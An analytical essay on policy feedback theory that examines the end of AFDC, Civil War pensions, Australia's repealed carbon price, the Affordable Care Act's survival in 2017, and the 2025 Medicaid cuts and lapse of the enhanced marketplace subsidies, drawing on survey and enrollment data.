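Earmarked funding can also weaken support for a program. It usually shields a program from budget cuts, because the program does not have to compete with other spending for money. But the surtax was earmarked, and the people who paid it could see exactly what the new benefits cost them.

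### The end of AFDC

Congress ended Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the cash welfare program, in 1996, even though it had existed since 1935. Its replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, set time limits and work requirements. The federal government also stopped matching whatever the states spent and instead gave each state a fixed grant, so poor families no longer had a federal right to assistance.

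Replacing AFDC did little harm to anyone except its recipients, who had little power to stop it. *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy* (Soss and Schram 2006) quotes the political scientist Jacob Hacker, who described AFDC as a "fiscally tiny program" that never served more than 6 percent of the population. The mothers Soss had interviewed for his earlier book had learned from caseworkers that speaking up was useless. Many white Americans associated welfare with Black people and with laziness, and politicians had been campaigning against it for decades.

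AFDC also lacked the allies that have protected Medicaid. No industry depended on welfare checks the way hospitals and nursing homes depend on Medicaid payments. Many governors wanted control over welfare more than they wanted open-ended federal money. Congress based the fixed grants on spending in the early 1990s, when the rolls were near their peak, so states had money to spare as the number of recipients fell.

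By then, states had spent years experimenting with work programs as alternatives. Bill Clinton campaigned in 1992 on a promise to "end welfare as we know it." He hoped to combine work requirements with more generous support, but Republicans won Congress in 1994 and gained control of the details.

AFDC's own design caused only some of its unpopularity. Congress had meant it to let mothers stay at home with their children, which looked increasingly odd once most mothers had jobs. Racial prejudice, which also contributed, was older than the program. These influences make it difficult to separate the effects of AFDC's design from those of social change.

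### Whether ending welfare changed public opinion

Some Democrats hoped that the 1996 reform would create a new kind of feedback. They argued that if recipients had to work, voters would stop seeing them as undeserving, racial resentment would fade, and the public would support more generous help for the poor. Joe Soss and Sanford Schram tested these predictions with two long-running national surveys. They compared opinion before 1992 with opinion after 1997 and left out the years between because the campaign for reform had temporarily inflamed opinion.

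Welfare became less prominent. The share of people who named it among the country's most important problems was between 8 and 12 percent from 1976 to 1986, rose to 26.6 percent in 1996, and fell to 4.8 percent in 2000.

Opinions about poor people hardly changed. Americans were as likely as before to blame poverty on a lack of effort, and white respondents who thought that Black people lacked motivation remained more likely to oppose welfare spending. Opposition to government action to raise poor people's living standards increased. Voters who opposed welfare did not move toward the Democrats. The fuller version of the study, *A Public Transformed?* (2007), treats the reform as a failed attempt by policymakers to reshape opinion through policy.

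In 2001, about 61 percent of people who had heard of the welfare reform said it was working well, and most of those who said so gave the work requirement as the main reason. Soss and Schram suggest that the public approved of making recipients work because it thought they had been avoiding work, so the new rules confirmed the stereotype. They also point out that welfare was highly visible but remote from most people's lives. Few voters knew a recipient well enough for experience to contradict what politicians and the press had told them.

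The study compares periods and has no control group, so it cannot show what opinion would have been without the reform. Other events might have hidden a modest improvement. Social Security also faded from public concern after 2000, when terrorism and the Iraq war took up more attention, so the reform was not the only reason welfare became less prominent. But the predicted rise in generosity was supposed to be large enough to change American politics, and survey responses moved in the opposite direction.

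### Civil War pensions

Civil War pensions produced both kinds of feedback and were never repealed. As Congress made the pensions more generous, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, their main organization, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for further increases. The Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies and had its own interest in expansion. In 1893 the pensions took up around 40 percent of federal revenue.

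Civil War veterans kept their pensions, and the last recipient, a veteran's daughter, died in 2020. The feedback was self-reinforcing for the people already covered, but it was self-undermining for the idea of similar benefits for everyone else, because the patronage scandal had turned reformers against that idea.

Eligibility rules also limited how long the constituency for Civil War pensions could last. Social Security gains new recipients every year as workers retire, but nobody could join the Union army after 1865. Veterans of later wars formed their own organizations and won separate benefits. The Grand Army of the Republic lost influence as its members died, even though they had not stopped supporting the pensions.

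### Australia's carbon price

From July 2012, Australia charged several hundred of its largest polluters A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emitted. Julia Gillard's Labor government expected higher prices to cost the average household A$9.90 a week. To compensate, it offered an average of A$10.10 a week through tax cuts and higher pensions and family payments.

The conservative opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to repeal what he called the carbon tax and keep the tax cuts and pension increases. For a household that believed both sets of figures, repeal would remove a cost of A$9.90 a week and leave the A$10.10 in compensation unchanged. Labor had compensated voters without giving them a reason to defend the carbon price. To give them one, it would have had to make the payments visibly depend on the revenue, for example by sending each household a regular carbon dividend. Even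 that might have failed, since people may not notice a dividend or believe that it covers their costs.

Abbott's coalition won the September 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Gillard had made his task easier by saying before the 2010 election that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. Electricity bills were also rising for other reasons, mainly spending on power lines, but voters could easily blame the new charge. Abbott also offered an alternative, a fund to pay companies to reduce emissions.

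Businesses had only two years to make investments that depended on the carbon price. Industries that expected to lose from it had already organized and fought earlier proposals, so the repeal is a better example of politicians exploiting losses than of unforeseen harm. It may not be policy feedback at all if the same coalition would have won and repealed any carbon price, however well designed. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank in Labor's package that lends to renewable energy projects, survived because senators who voted to end the carbon price refused to abolish it.

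### Conditions for survival and the risk of hindsight

The programs that ended had recipients who were few, poorly organized or able to keep their benefits after repeal, and it cost little to return to an earlier arrangement or move to a new one. With the 1988 act and the carbon price, people also saw the costs before they had much experience of the benefits. Social Security, by contrast, has tens of millions of recipients who would lose from its repeal, and the double-payment problem makes it expensive to replace.

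These conditions do not always lead to repeal, however. Social Security also collected taxes for three years before it paid any monthly pensions, and it survived. AFDC lasted six decades even though its recipients had almost no influence.

Scholars may therefore be tempted to choose a feedback effect that fits after they know the outcome. Older people attacked the 1988 act, which scholars can explain by the concentrated losses that the surtax created. If older people had rallied behind the act instead, scholars could have explained that Medicare had organized them to defend their benefits. A theory that can explain both reactions has not predicted either one. Almost every program has some satisfied recipients and some aggrieved taxpayers, and each of the five types of effect can work in both directions, so an analyst can nearly always find one that matches the outcome.

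To test the theory fairly, researchers would state in advance which groups they expect to mobilize, on which side and how soon. They would also include programs that had the same weaknesses as the repealed ones but survived, since studies of famous repeals leave those out.

An analyst could have made such a prediction about the 1988 act. In October 1988, before any of the new benefits had started, Christensen and Kasten published estimates of who would gain and lose. Comparing each group's new premiums with its new benefits would have led the analyst to expect better-off retirees to object. But the same paper reported that even high-income enrollees would get more from Medicare over their lifetimes than they put in, and an analyst who used that figure would have expected them to accept the surtax. To test the theory, the analyst would have had to choose between the two comparisons before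 the protests began.

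## The Affordable Care Act from enactment to the failed repeal of 2017

Oberlander and Weaver's *Unraveling from Within?* (2015) predicted that each further year of the Affordable Care Act would make it harder for Republicans to repeal, even if they won the presidency in 2016, because more patients and more of the medical industry would come to depend on it. Most studies of repealed programs lack such an advance prediction. The paper also noted that the law was still unpopular five years after Congress passed it. In July 2017 a repeal bill failed in the Senate by one vote. Public opinion turned in the law's favor only after its opponents had gained the power to repeal it.

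### What the law offered and who noticed

Obama and his allies believed that Bill Clinton's health plan had failed in 1994 because it alarmed people who already had insurance. They therefore left Medicare, Medicaid and employers' plans in place and tried to fill the gaps between them, which meant helping different people in different ways.

| Part of the law | Who gained | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
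| Medicaid expansion | Adults on low incomes, in states that took part | New coverage, often under a state's own brand name |
| Subsidies for private insurance | People without other coverage and with incomes up to four times the poverty line | A lower monthly bill, from a private insurer |
| Coverage on a parent's plan until age 26 | Young adults | Little change, since the plan was usually an employer's |
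| Ban on refusing sick applicants or charging them more | Anyone who might one day buy insurance alone | Nothing, until they fell ill or lost a job |
| Better drug coverage in Medicare | Older people with large prescription bills | A smaller bill at the pharmacy |

Even the subsidies could be hard to appreciate. Suppose a woman earns $25,000 and the law caps her payment for a standard plan at 6 percent of her income, or $1,500 a year. If the plan costs $5,000, the government pays the other $3,500. If the price rises to $6,000, the government pays $4,500 and she still pays $1,500. Her neighbor earns slightly too much for a subsidy, so he pays the whole $1,000 increase. He knows how much more he is paying, but she may not know that the law protected her from the same increase.

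The number of Americans without insurance fell by more than 20 million, to about 28 million in 2016, according to *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017* (Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues, 2018). The newly insured were a large group of potential defenders of the law. But unlike pensioners, a Medicaid patient and a 24-year-old on her father's plan had little reason to think of themselves as recipients of the same program.

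### Why support did not grow before 2017

Congress scheduled some benefits to begin in 2010, including the rule for young adults and the improvements to Medicare, but the Medicaid expansion and the subsidies did not start until 2014. Obama's adviser David Axelrod had expected that once Americans knew the law they would be "very, very happy with it." In March 2015, after the uninsured population had fallen by roughly 9 to 12 million in a year, 47 percent of Americans opposed the law and 40 percent favored it.

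Oberlander and Weaver attribute part of the law's trouble to the bargains made to get it through Congress. Obama limited spending to about $1 trillion over ten years and promised to offset all of it with savings and taxes. This limit made the insurance less generous, and many of the new plans had high deductibles and a narrow choice of doctors. About half a trillion dollars of the offset was to come from slower growth in Medicare's payments, mainly to hospitals and private insurers. Opponents could then tell older people that they were paying for everyone else's coverage.

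The best-known burden was the individual mandate, which required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty. It was meant to stop healthy people from waiting until they fell ill to buy coverage, since insurers could no longer turn away the sick. The Congressional Budget Office expected only about 4 million people to pay the penalty in 2016, because most of the projected 30 million uninsured would be exempt. Yet the mandate was one of the features people most associated with the law.

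Other losses surprised the law's drafters. In the fall of 2013, the federal enrollment website, healthcare.gov, broke down. It served about three dozen states whose governments had declined to build their own. At the same time, insurers canceled policies that did not meet the new standards. Only about 5 percent of Americans had bought their own insurance before the law, and many who lost a policy could get a subsidized replacement. But Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them.

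In *The Past, Present, And Possible Future Of Public Opinion* (2020), Mollyann Brodie and her colleagues at KFF, a health research organization, reviewed 102 national polls from 2010 to 2019 and found only two lasting shifts in opinion. The first was a drop in support after the technical problems of 2013, which supports Oberlander and Weaver's emphasis on administrative failure. The subsidies and the Medicaid expansion began a few months later but produced no lasting rise.

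Many people also wrongly thought that higher premiums in the law's insurance marketplaces would affect them. In KFF's *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (2017), taken that August, 76 percent of respondents said that the increases would affect everyone with health insurance, and six in ten expected them to hurt their own families. The increases affected only people who bought their own coverage, and about 10 million people used the marketplaces.

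Individual-level data show how people could value a benefit from the law and still dislike the law. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* (Jacobs and Mettler 2018) draws on interviews with 1,200 adults in the fall of 2010, 792 of whom took part again in 2012 and 2014. Respondents said how much the law had affected their family's access to care and, in a separate question, whether they viewed it favorably.

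Personal experience clearly affected the first answer. Among otherwise similar people, those who gained insurance had 2.7 times the odds of reporting a greater effect on access as those who were insured throughout. That difference would raise a 50 percent chance of giving the higher answer to 73 percent. Party identification had no significant influence on how these answers changed.

Neither gaining insurance nor receiving a subsidy, however, had a significant effect on support for the law as a whole. Party and trust in government did, and people who had remained uninsured became less favorable. The strongest predictor was the belief that the law was good for the country. That result is hard to interpret because asking people whether a law is good for the country is close to asking whether they support it. If getting insurance led people to think that the law helped the country, controlling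 for that belief would hide part of the effect of getting insurance.

The political scientists William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins offer a different explanation, that the law changed minds in opposite directions. Gains in support among people it helped could cancel out losses among people who faced higher prices or penalties. Suppose that 8 percent of adults gain coverage and become 15 points more likely to favor the law, while 6 percent face new costs and become 20 points less likely to favor it. The first group raises national support by 1.2 points and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the total does not change. Flat polling is therefore weak evidence that a program has had no feedback effects, though it does mean that the program has not created more supporters than opponents.

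### The repeal bills

House Republicans had voted more than fifty times to end the law while Obama could veto any bill that reached him. In January 2017 they gained a president who would sign a repeal bill. They also planned to use budget reconciliation, which allows some bills to pass the Senate with a simple majority. The law lost the two barriers that, in Oberlander and Weaver's view, had protected it until then.

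The House passed its bill on May 4 by 217 votes to 213. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Republicans held 52 seats in the Senate, so they could lose two votes and still pass a bill with the vice president breaking the tie.

Republican governors were divided over the cuts to Medicaid, which Brian Sandoval of Nevada and John Kasich of Ohio publicly opposed. By May, 31 states and Washington, D.C., had expanded Medicaid, and from 2020 the federal government was to pay 90 percent of the cost of covering the people added. If a new enrollee cost $6,000 a year, the state would pay $600. Without the enhanced federal money, a state would have to pay up to several thousand dollars more per person or end the coverage.

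Three Senate votes in late July suggest how much this mattered:

- On July 25 a plan to repeal and replace the law received 43 votes.
- On July 26 a bill to repeal most of its spending after two years, with no replacement, received 45. Seven Republicans voted against it, five of them from states that had expanded Medicaid.
- On July 28 a much smaller bill, known as "skinny repeal," received 49. It left the Medicaid expansion alone and mainly ended the penalties for people without insurance and employers that did not offer it.

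Four of the seven Republicans who had opposed the second bill voted for the third. Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain did not, and it failed by 51 votes to 49. The Senate thus came closest to passing the repeal bill that took the least from Medicaid patients and state budgets. But state interests do not explain every vote. Collins's state, Maine, had not expanded Medicaid, and McCain objected that his party had bypassed the normal committee process.

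Hospitals, doctors and insurers had helped defeat earlier attempts at health reform, but in 2017 their main associations defended the law. Hoornbeek and colleagues found 95 public statements and letters to Congress from seven national groups. The American Medical Association and two hospital associations produced 58 of them, and the insurers' association another 12. All four opposed at least one repeal bill. The Chamber of Commerce and the main small-business lobby still opposed the law, but produced only seven documents each.

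These positions mostly matched the groups' financial interests. A study commissioned by the hospital associations predicted that repeal would cost hospitals at least $165 billion in revenue. Insurers wanted to keep the subsidies and Medicaid contracts that brought them customers. The Chamber of Commerce joined the medical groups on one issue, the payments that lowered patients' charges in the marketplaces.

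However, a count of documents does not measure influence, and the law did not create all of the industry's support. Democrats had negotiated with these groups in 2009 and designed the law to bring them paying customers, so some had reason to cooperate before any money arrived. But repeal would have hurt them more in 2017 than in 2010, because they had since built their businesses around the new customers.

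After the vote, KFF found that 60 percent of Americans thought it was good that the bill had failed. This group included 34 percent of the public who did not want the law repealed and another 23 percent who supported repeal but had concerns about that bill. Republicans had campaigned for years against a law with visible faults, but in 2017 they had to defend alternatives with faults of their own.

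### The end of the mandate penalty

In December 2017, Republicans used a tax bill to reduce the mandate penalty to zero starting in 2019. The penalty had few natural defenders because nobody received money from it. Ending it was also expected to save the government money on subsidies and Medicaid, because fewer people would enroll, and those savings helped pay for the tax cuts.

Opinion about the mandate depended on how pollsters asked about it. Most polls had found it unpopular, but when KFF asked in August 2017 about steps the administration could take to make the law fail, 65 percent of the public disapproved of it ceasing to enforce the mandate.

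Many analysts had considered the penalty essential to the marketplaces, but the marketplaces survived without it, partly because of the subsidies. When healthy people leave and premiums rise, subsidized customers still pay the same share of their income, so they have little reason to leave too. By eliminating the penalty, Republicans had removed one of the law's most resented features and left its benefits in place.

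### The theory of policy threat

Mettler and colleagues argue that a program's effects on opinion depend on two conditions outside the program: how divided the parties are and whether opponents can remove it. They set out four combinations of these conditions.

| | Parties not far apart | Parties far apart |
|---|---|---|
| No serious threat | The program's design shapes opinion (the GI Bill) | Party loyalty drowns out experience (the health law, 2010–2016) |
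| Serious threat | Feedback grows stronger (Social Security, 1981) | Feedback grows stronger despite party loyalty (the health law, 2017–2018) |

They propose that a threat could have this effect by making people notice benefits they had taken for granted and by triggering loss aversion. They also expect the reaction to extend beyond recipients to their relatives, and to people who like knowing they could get coverage if they needed it.

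To test this, they extended the panel that Jacobs and Mettler had used. The original 1,200 people were a national sample of 1,000 plus 200 more adults under 65 with household incomes below $35,000. The researchers added 276 people in later rounds and interviewed the panel every second fall until 2018, when 949 took part. Only 524 of the original members answered all five times. By 2016, 38 percent of those who had disliked the law in 2010 had dropped out, compared with 34 percent of those who had liked it. The researchers used weights to correct for such differences.

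Respondents rated the law from 1, strongly unfavorable, to 9, strongly favorable. The analysis asks whether people rated it higher in 2018 than their previous rating, party, income and other characteristics would predict. On average, they did, by 0.44 points. When Mettler and colleagues let the rise vary by party, they obtained

rise in 2018 = 0.840 − 0.096 × party,

where party runs from 1 for a strong Republican to 7 for a strong Democrat. The rise was therefore about 0.74 points for strong Republicans, 0.46 for independents and 0.17 for strong Democrats. Republicans still disliked the law, with strong Republicans moving from around 3 to around 4 on the scale.

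The rise was also larger among people with low incomes, by 0.50 to 0.65 points depending on the other variables in the model. But in Campbell's study of the 1980s, threats to Social Security mobilized poorer and richer older people about equally. The health law's low-income recipients may have had more to learn about how it helped them, since they had benefited for several years without becoming noticeably more favorable toward it.

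In 2018, strong Democrats in the panel said that health care mattered more to their choice of candidate than it had before, while strong Republicans said it mattered less. In earlier years, when repeal was out of reach, the two parties' supporters had given the issue fairly similar weight.

### How much the panel proves

The panel follows the same people over time, so changes in who answered the survey are less of a problem than in ordinary polls. But its only measure of threat is the year 2018, so anything else that changed opinion of the law between fall 2016 and fall 2018 would be counted as an effect of the threat.

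The supplement *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and Case of the Affordable Care Act* examines national survey trends on two other subjects to try to rule out a general shift in opinion after Trump's election. Support for Social Security spending had been stable since the 1980s and stayed stable. The share of people who wanted less immigration had been falling since 2010, with no sudden change after 2016. These trends make it less likely that people moved left on everything, but they cannot rule out other causes specific to health care, such as the marketplaces' recovery from their early failures.

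The finding that Republicans moved most is also less certain because people who already gave the law a 9, the top rating, could not raise it. The supplement shows that 33 percent of Democrats gave a 9 in 2016 and 40 percent did in 2018, when another 17 percent gave an 8. The researchers tried to address this with a Tobit regression, a method for scores that bunch at a limit. With so many answers at the top of the scale, the method should normally give somewhat different estimates. Yet the seven main coefficients reported match the original ones to three decimal places, so the check offers little reassurance.

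A third result does not fit the theory well. The rise was largest among people who said the law had not affected their family's access to care. By 2018 they rated the law about as highly as those who said it had helped "a great deal." Mettler and colleagues conclude that the threat of repeal made people appreciate benefits they had overlooked. But people who had come to appreciate a benefit should presumably have stopped saying they had none. They may instead have been worried about relatives or the country, or have reacted to the direction of policy without thinking of any benefit, as in the thermostatic model.

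### Opinion once the threat receded

KFF's polls show the same shift sooner and in a larger sample of the public. In November 2016, 43 percent of Americans viewed the law favorably. By August 2017, 52 percent viewed it favorably and 39 percent unfavorably. Favorable views rose 7 points among Democrats, 11 among independents and 9 among Republicans (from 12 to 21 percent). This was the second of the two lasting shifts that Brodie's review identified.

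Policy feedback and the thermostatic model both predict this rise, but they differ on what happens after the threat has passed. In the thermostatic model's notation, suppose that people's preferred level of government help with health insurance, P*, is 100 and that actual policy, P, is 105. Relative preference, R, is P* − P, or −5, so people want slightly less help. If repeal would cut policy to 60 and people react as though it had already happened, R jumps to +40. In the thermostatic model, R falls back to −5 once repeal fails and people see that policy is still at 105. Under policy feedback, if people came to value the law because of the threat and P* rose to 115, R would settle at +10.

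Democrats won the House in November 2018, which ended any chance of repeal in Congress for the time being, but support for the law did not fall back. In late 2019 the law was more popular than ever, according to KFF's review. KFF's *Tracking the Public’s Views on the ACA* has recorded more favorable than unfavorable opinion overall since 2017. By 2024 about six in ten Americans viewed the law favorably.

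The figures for 2019 are a weak test because the threat to the law had not fully receded. A group of Republican-led states, with the administration's support, was asking the courts to strike down the whole law, and the Supreme Court did not reject the case until June 2021. The years after that are a better test. Congress had increased the subsidies in March 2021, and marketplace enrollment rose from about 12 million that year to more than 21 million in 2024. The program had therefore grown while the danger of repeal had shrunk. Under a thermostatic model with a fixed preferred level of policy, support for the law should have fallen, but it was higher than in 2017.

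This favors policy feedback, though it does not show that the threat of repeal in 2017 changed people's preferences. The larger subsidies gave millions more people a reason to like the law. The end of the penalty also made the law less of a burden on people who did not want insurance. That change came after support rose in 2017, so it could not have caused the rise, but it may have helped sustain it. The pandemic may also have made people value insurance more, whoever provided it.

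Favorability is also an imperfect measure of relative preference, since a person can like the law and still want the government to do no more. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the same people every year both whether they liked the law and whether they wanted more or less government help with insurance.

Any convergence between the parties was brief. Brodie's review found that the gap between them had grown by 2019, even though both KFF and the panel recorded gains among Republicans in 2017 and 2018. An earlier article on the same polls, *Partisanship, Polling, and the Affordable Care Act* (2019), concluded that views of the law had not measurably improved as people gained experience with it. The effects of experience and threat are hard to separate in national averages, but the timing suggests that a few months in which people might have lost their benefits raised the law's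 popularity more than years of receiving them.

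## Health insurance aid cut in 2025 with millions enrolled

In 2025 Republicans again held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and this time they cut health insurance aid that millions were using. In July President Trump signed a budget law that reduced Medicaid spending, and in December Congress let enhanced subsidies for private insurance expire. Both cuts should be hard to explain with policy feedback theory, because the threat of repeal in 2017 had made the Affordable Care Act more popular. Since then, nine more states had also expanded Medicaid, and the marketplaces had roughly doubled in size.

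### Medicaid cuts that begin after an election

The July law, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, is expected to cut Medicaid by more than $900 billion over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). About 70 million people had Medicaid when it passed. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law as a whole to leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034, mostly through the Medicaid changes. In a KFF poll that June, almost two-thirds of the public viewed the bill unfavorably.

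The work requirement will probably affect more people than any other change. Chatlani explains in *Percentage of people without health insurance is growing* that from January 2027, many Medicaid recipients will have to prove they spend at least 80 hours a month working or doing approved community service, and that states will have to check eligibility every six months. People who work enough hours but fail to document them can also lose coverage. The law also bars people who lose Medicaid under the work requirement from getting subsidized marketplace insurance.

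Republicans avoided some of the opposition they had faced in 2017, and may have learned from it. The 2017 repeal bills would have cut the federal share of Medicaid expansion costs, which gave governors a reason to object. The 2025 law kept the 90 percent share and saved much of its money by covering fewer people. It exempted people with disabilities and parents of younger children from the work requirement, and it set aside $50 billion for rural health care, which eased hospitals' objections. Pierson found the same tactics, dividing recipients and compensating some of the losers, in Reagan's and Thatcher's cuts.

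The law's timing also helped its supporters. Members of Congress voted in July 2025 and faced voters in November 2026, two months before the work requirement was due to begin. Except in states that started early, no voter could yet have lost Medicaid because of it. Medicaid enrollment had by then fallen by about 5 million, or 7 percent, since the law passed, but most of the law's largest changes had not taken effect and so cannot account for the drop. The schedule also reflected a desire for faster savings, which led conservatives to move the requirement up from 2029, the start date in the first House draft.

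A simpler explanation for the different outcomes in 2017 and 2025 is that Republicans held one more Senate seat in 2025. Three Republican senators voted against the last repeal bill in 2017 and three against the budget law in 2025, but the extra seat gave Republicans 50 votes in 2025 and let the vice president break the tie. The budget law also contained large tax cuts, so a Republican who disliked the Medicaid provisions could not vote against them without also voting against the tax cuts.

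### What the enhanced subsidies were worth

Congress enlarged the marketplace subsidies in 2021 as pandemic relief, and in 2022 it extended the increase through 2025. A permanent extension would have raised the official cost of the 2022 law. The larger subsidies reduced the share of income that people had to pay for a standard plan, to zero for those with the lowest incomes. They also helped people with incomes above four times the poverty line, who had previously received no subsidy. By 2025, more than 20 million people were getting help with their premiums.

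TechTarget's *State-based subsidies saved some ACA Marketplace losses* (2026) gives figures for a 40-year-old with an income of twice the poverty line, about $31,000:

| Per month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's price for a silver plan | $496 | $624 |
| Government's share | $446 | $452 |
| Customer's share | $50 | $172 |

The government paid about the same amount in both years, so the customer paid nearly all of the insurer's price increase, an extra $1,464 over the year. Under the enhanced subsidies, her share would have stayed at about 2 percent of her income instead of rising to 6.6 percent.

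Some people just above the income limit faced much larger increases. Under the enhanced subsidies, a single 60-year-old earning $63,000 would have paid at most 8.5 percent of his income, or about $446 a month. In 2026 he would have received no subsidy. Insurers in most states can charge a 60-year-old a little over twice what they charge a 40-year-old, so the same plan would have cost him about $1,300 a month.

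In KFF's polls in the fall of 2025, about three-quarters of Americans, including at least half of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend the enhanced subsidies. But shortly before the fight in Congress began, about six in ten had heard little or nothing about the subsidies being due to expire.

### The shutdown and the votes to extend

Senate Democrats did not have the votes to extend the subsidies, but Republicans needed some Democratic votes to fund the government. Most Democrats refused to support a spending bill without an extension, and the government shut down for 43 days starting on October 1, 2025.

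The shutdown hurt people with no particular stake in marketplace insurance, including unpaid federal workers and families waiting for food assistance. The largest federal employees' union, normally a Democratic ally, called for it to end. In November eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with Republicans to reopen the government in exchange for a promised Senate vote on the subsidies.

The Senate held that vote on December 11. A three-year extension won 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favor, but needed 60. House Republican leaders did not want a vote, so four Republicans joined Democrats in signing a petition that forced one. On January 8, 2026, a week after the subsidies had expired, the House passed the three-year extension by 230 votes to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor. It then stalled in the Senate.

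### How an expiry date changes the odds

An extension of the enhanced subsidies won majorities in both chambers, but never enough votes to become law. If the subsidies had been permanent, the same votes cast against a repeal bill would have saved them. In 2017 opponents of the health law had to pass a bill, and defenders needed to block it only once. In 2025 defenders had to pass a bill themselves because the subsidies would expire unless Congress acted.

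A permanent subsidy can be more likely to survive than an expiring one even when opinion of the two is the same. Suppose that a bill must clear the House, the Senate and the president, and that a subsidy's defenders have an even and independent chance of prevailing at each. If the subsidy is permanent, its opponents must win all three to repeal it, which happens one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), so the subsidy survives seven times in eight. If the subsidy will expire, its defenders must win all three to extend it, so it survives one time in eight.

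The advantage shrinks when one party controls every stage and votes as a bloc. If the three outcomes always go the same way, the subsidy survives half the time with or without an expiry date. Republicans controlled all three stages in 2025, so they might have repealed even a permanent subsidy by adding the repeal to the July law. They would have had few votes to spare, because that law passed the Senate on a tie-breaking vote and four Republican senators later supported the extension. But those four may have found it easy to vote for the extension in December because they expected it to fail.

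A governing party can extend an expiring policy that it wants to keep. Much of Trump's 2017 tax law was also due to expire at the end of 2025, and the July law made many of those tax cuts permanent. Republicans passed that law through budget reconciliation and could have renewed the subsidies in the same bill.

### Sign-ups and paid enrollment

*Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report*, from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the marketplaces, counted 23.1 million people who chose a plan or were automatically renewed for 2026, a fall of 5 percent. This first count could understate the losses because people can sign up or be renewed and then fail to pay. Subsidized customers who fall behind usually have a three-month grace period before they lose coverage, so the government did not publish a count of paying customers until late June.

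| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up during open enrollment | about 24 million | 23.1 million |
| Still enrolled in February, after the grace period | 21.8 million | 19.2 million |
| Share of sign-ups still enrolled | 90% | 83% |

The February figures come from KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026), which used the agency's monthly data. A Department of Health and Human Services report puts the 2025 figure at 22.1 million, so estimates of the decline range from 2.6 million to 2.9 million. WKNO's *5 million have dropped ACA insurance* (2026) reported that 5 million people who signed up for 2026 had left or failed to pay, but the difference between 2026 sign-ups (23.1 million) and paid enrollment (19.2 million) is only 3.9 million. The 5 million figure is closer to the gap between 2025 sign-ups and 2026 paid enrollment.

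In Louisiana, sign-ups rose by about 1 percent, but paid enrollment fell by 27 percent. In Texas, a record of almost 4.2 million people chose plans, but more than 850,000 never activated them, according to an advocate quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Almost 5.2 million Texans lack health insurance* (2026). She thinks many had signed up hoping Congress would extend the subsidies. When the House voted on January 8, these people still counted as sign-ups. KFF expected enrollment to keep falling during the year, perhaps to 17.5 million, according to the Associated Press' *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026).

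Enrollment was still higher than in any year before 2024. The original 2010 subsidies, which do not expire, continued to protect most customers from the full price.

Survey estimates differ on how many people became uninsured. *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026) reports a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, in which the uninsured share of adults aged 19 to 64 rose from 8.9 percent in 2024 to 11.2 percent in 2026. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026), which uses a larger federal survey, estimates that 8.8 percent of people of all ages were uninsured between February and June 2026, compared with 8.3 percent in 2025. The difference, equivalent to 1.8 million people, was not statistically significant. Some people who left the marketplaces presumably found other insurance.

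### The argument over fraud

The administration said that the missing enrollees should not have been enrolled in the first place. In the Department of Health and Human Services report *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, Nelson, Malani and colleagues estimate that 5.6 million enrollments in 2025 were improper. Some people had misstated their incomes to get free plans, and brokers seeking commissions had signed up others without their knowledge. In 2024, 40 percent of people in one type of free plan made no medical claims, while the share was mostly below 25 percent in plans with even a modest premium. In 2025 the government canceled coverage for 250,000 people enrolled without their consent.

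Fraud was clearly a problem, but the estimate of its size is weak. Nelson and colleagues took total enrollment, subtracted the 2019 level and 6.1 million people they thought had switched from other coverage or had been uninsured, and classed the rest as improper. Anyone beyond those 6.1 million who bought insurance because it had become cheaper would therefore count as improperly enrolled. They also attribute the whole decline of 2.9 million to enforcement and none of it to price, although KFF found that the average premium payment rose by 58 percent.

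A KFF survey suggests that people changed or dropped marketplace coverage because of price. Nine percent of people who had this coverage in 2025 said they had become uninsured, which would be about 2 million people nationally. Eight in ten of those who had changed or lost their coverage gave cost as a reason. State figures also fit this explanation. Enrollment rose by 14 percent in New Mexico, which replaced all of the lost federal money, and fell by 32 percent in Ohio, which replaced none of it. But this comparison doesn't rule out fraud as an explanation, because New Mexico runs its own marketplace, while Ohio uses the federal one, where brokers could enroll people with fewer identity checks.

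The dispute also affects estimates of how many defenders the subsidies had. People who did not know they were enrolled could not defend their coverage, and those on free plans got no monthly bill to remind them of it. Counting every enrollee as a potential supporter therefore overstates how many there were, though nobody knows by how much.

### Party loyalty, scattered recipients and a young program

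Many of the people facing higher premiums lived in Republican districts. These districts held more than half of marketplace enrollees, and KFF found that more than four in ten adults who bought their own insurance were Republicans or leaned Republican. Yet only about 8 percent of the House Republicans who voted in January supported the extension. This suggests that party loyalty, or fear of primary voters, outweighed constituents' losses for most members. Some may also have sincerely objected to the cost, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated at about $350 billion over ten years for a permanent extension.

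Enrollees were also harder to organize than pensioners. The Associated Press lists gig workers, farmers, ranchers and hairstylists among the people who rely on marketplace plans. They have no common employer or union, and many leave the marketplaces as soon as they find a job with insurance. Insurers and hospitals lobbied for the extension, but insurers can leave a shrinking market, as Cigna and several others have decided to do for 2027.

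Age alone doesn't convincingly explain why the enhanced subsidies ended. They were less than five years old, so people had had little time to build their lives around them, but Congress also cut the Medicaid expansion, which had been running for more than a decade in many states. The effect of the subsidies' age also can't be separated from that of their expiry date, because Congress had scheduled them to end while they were still new.

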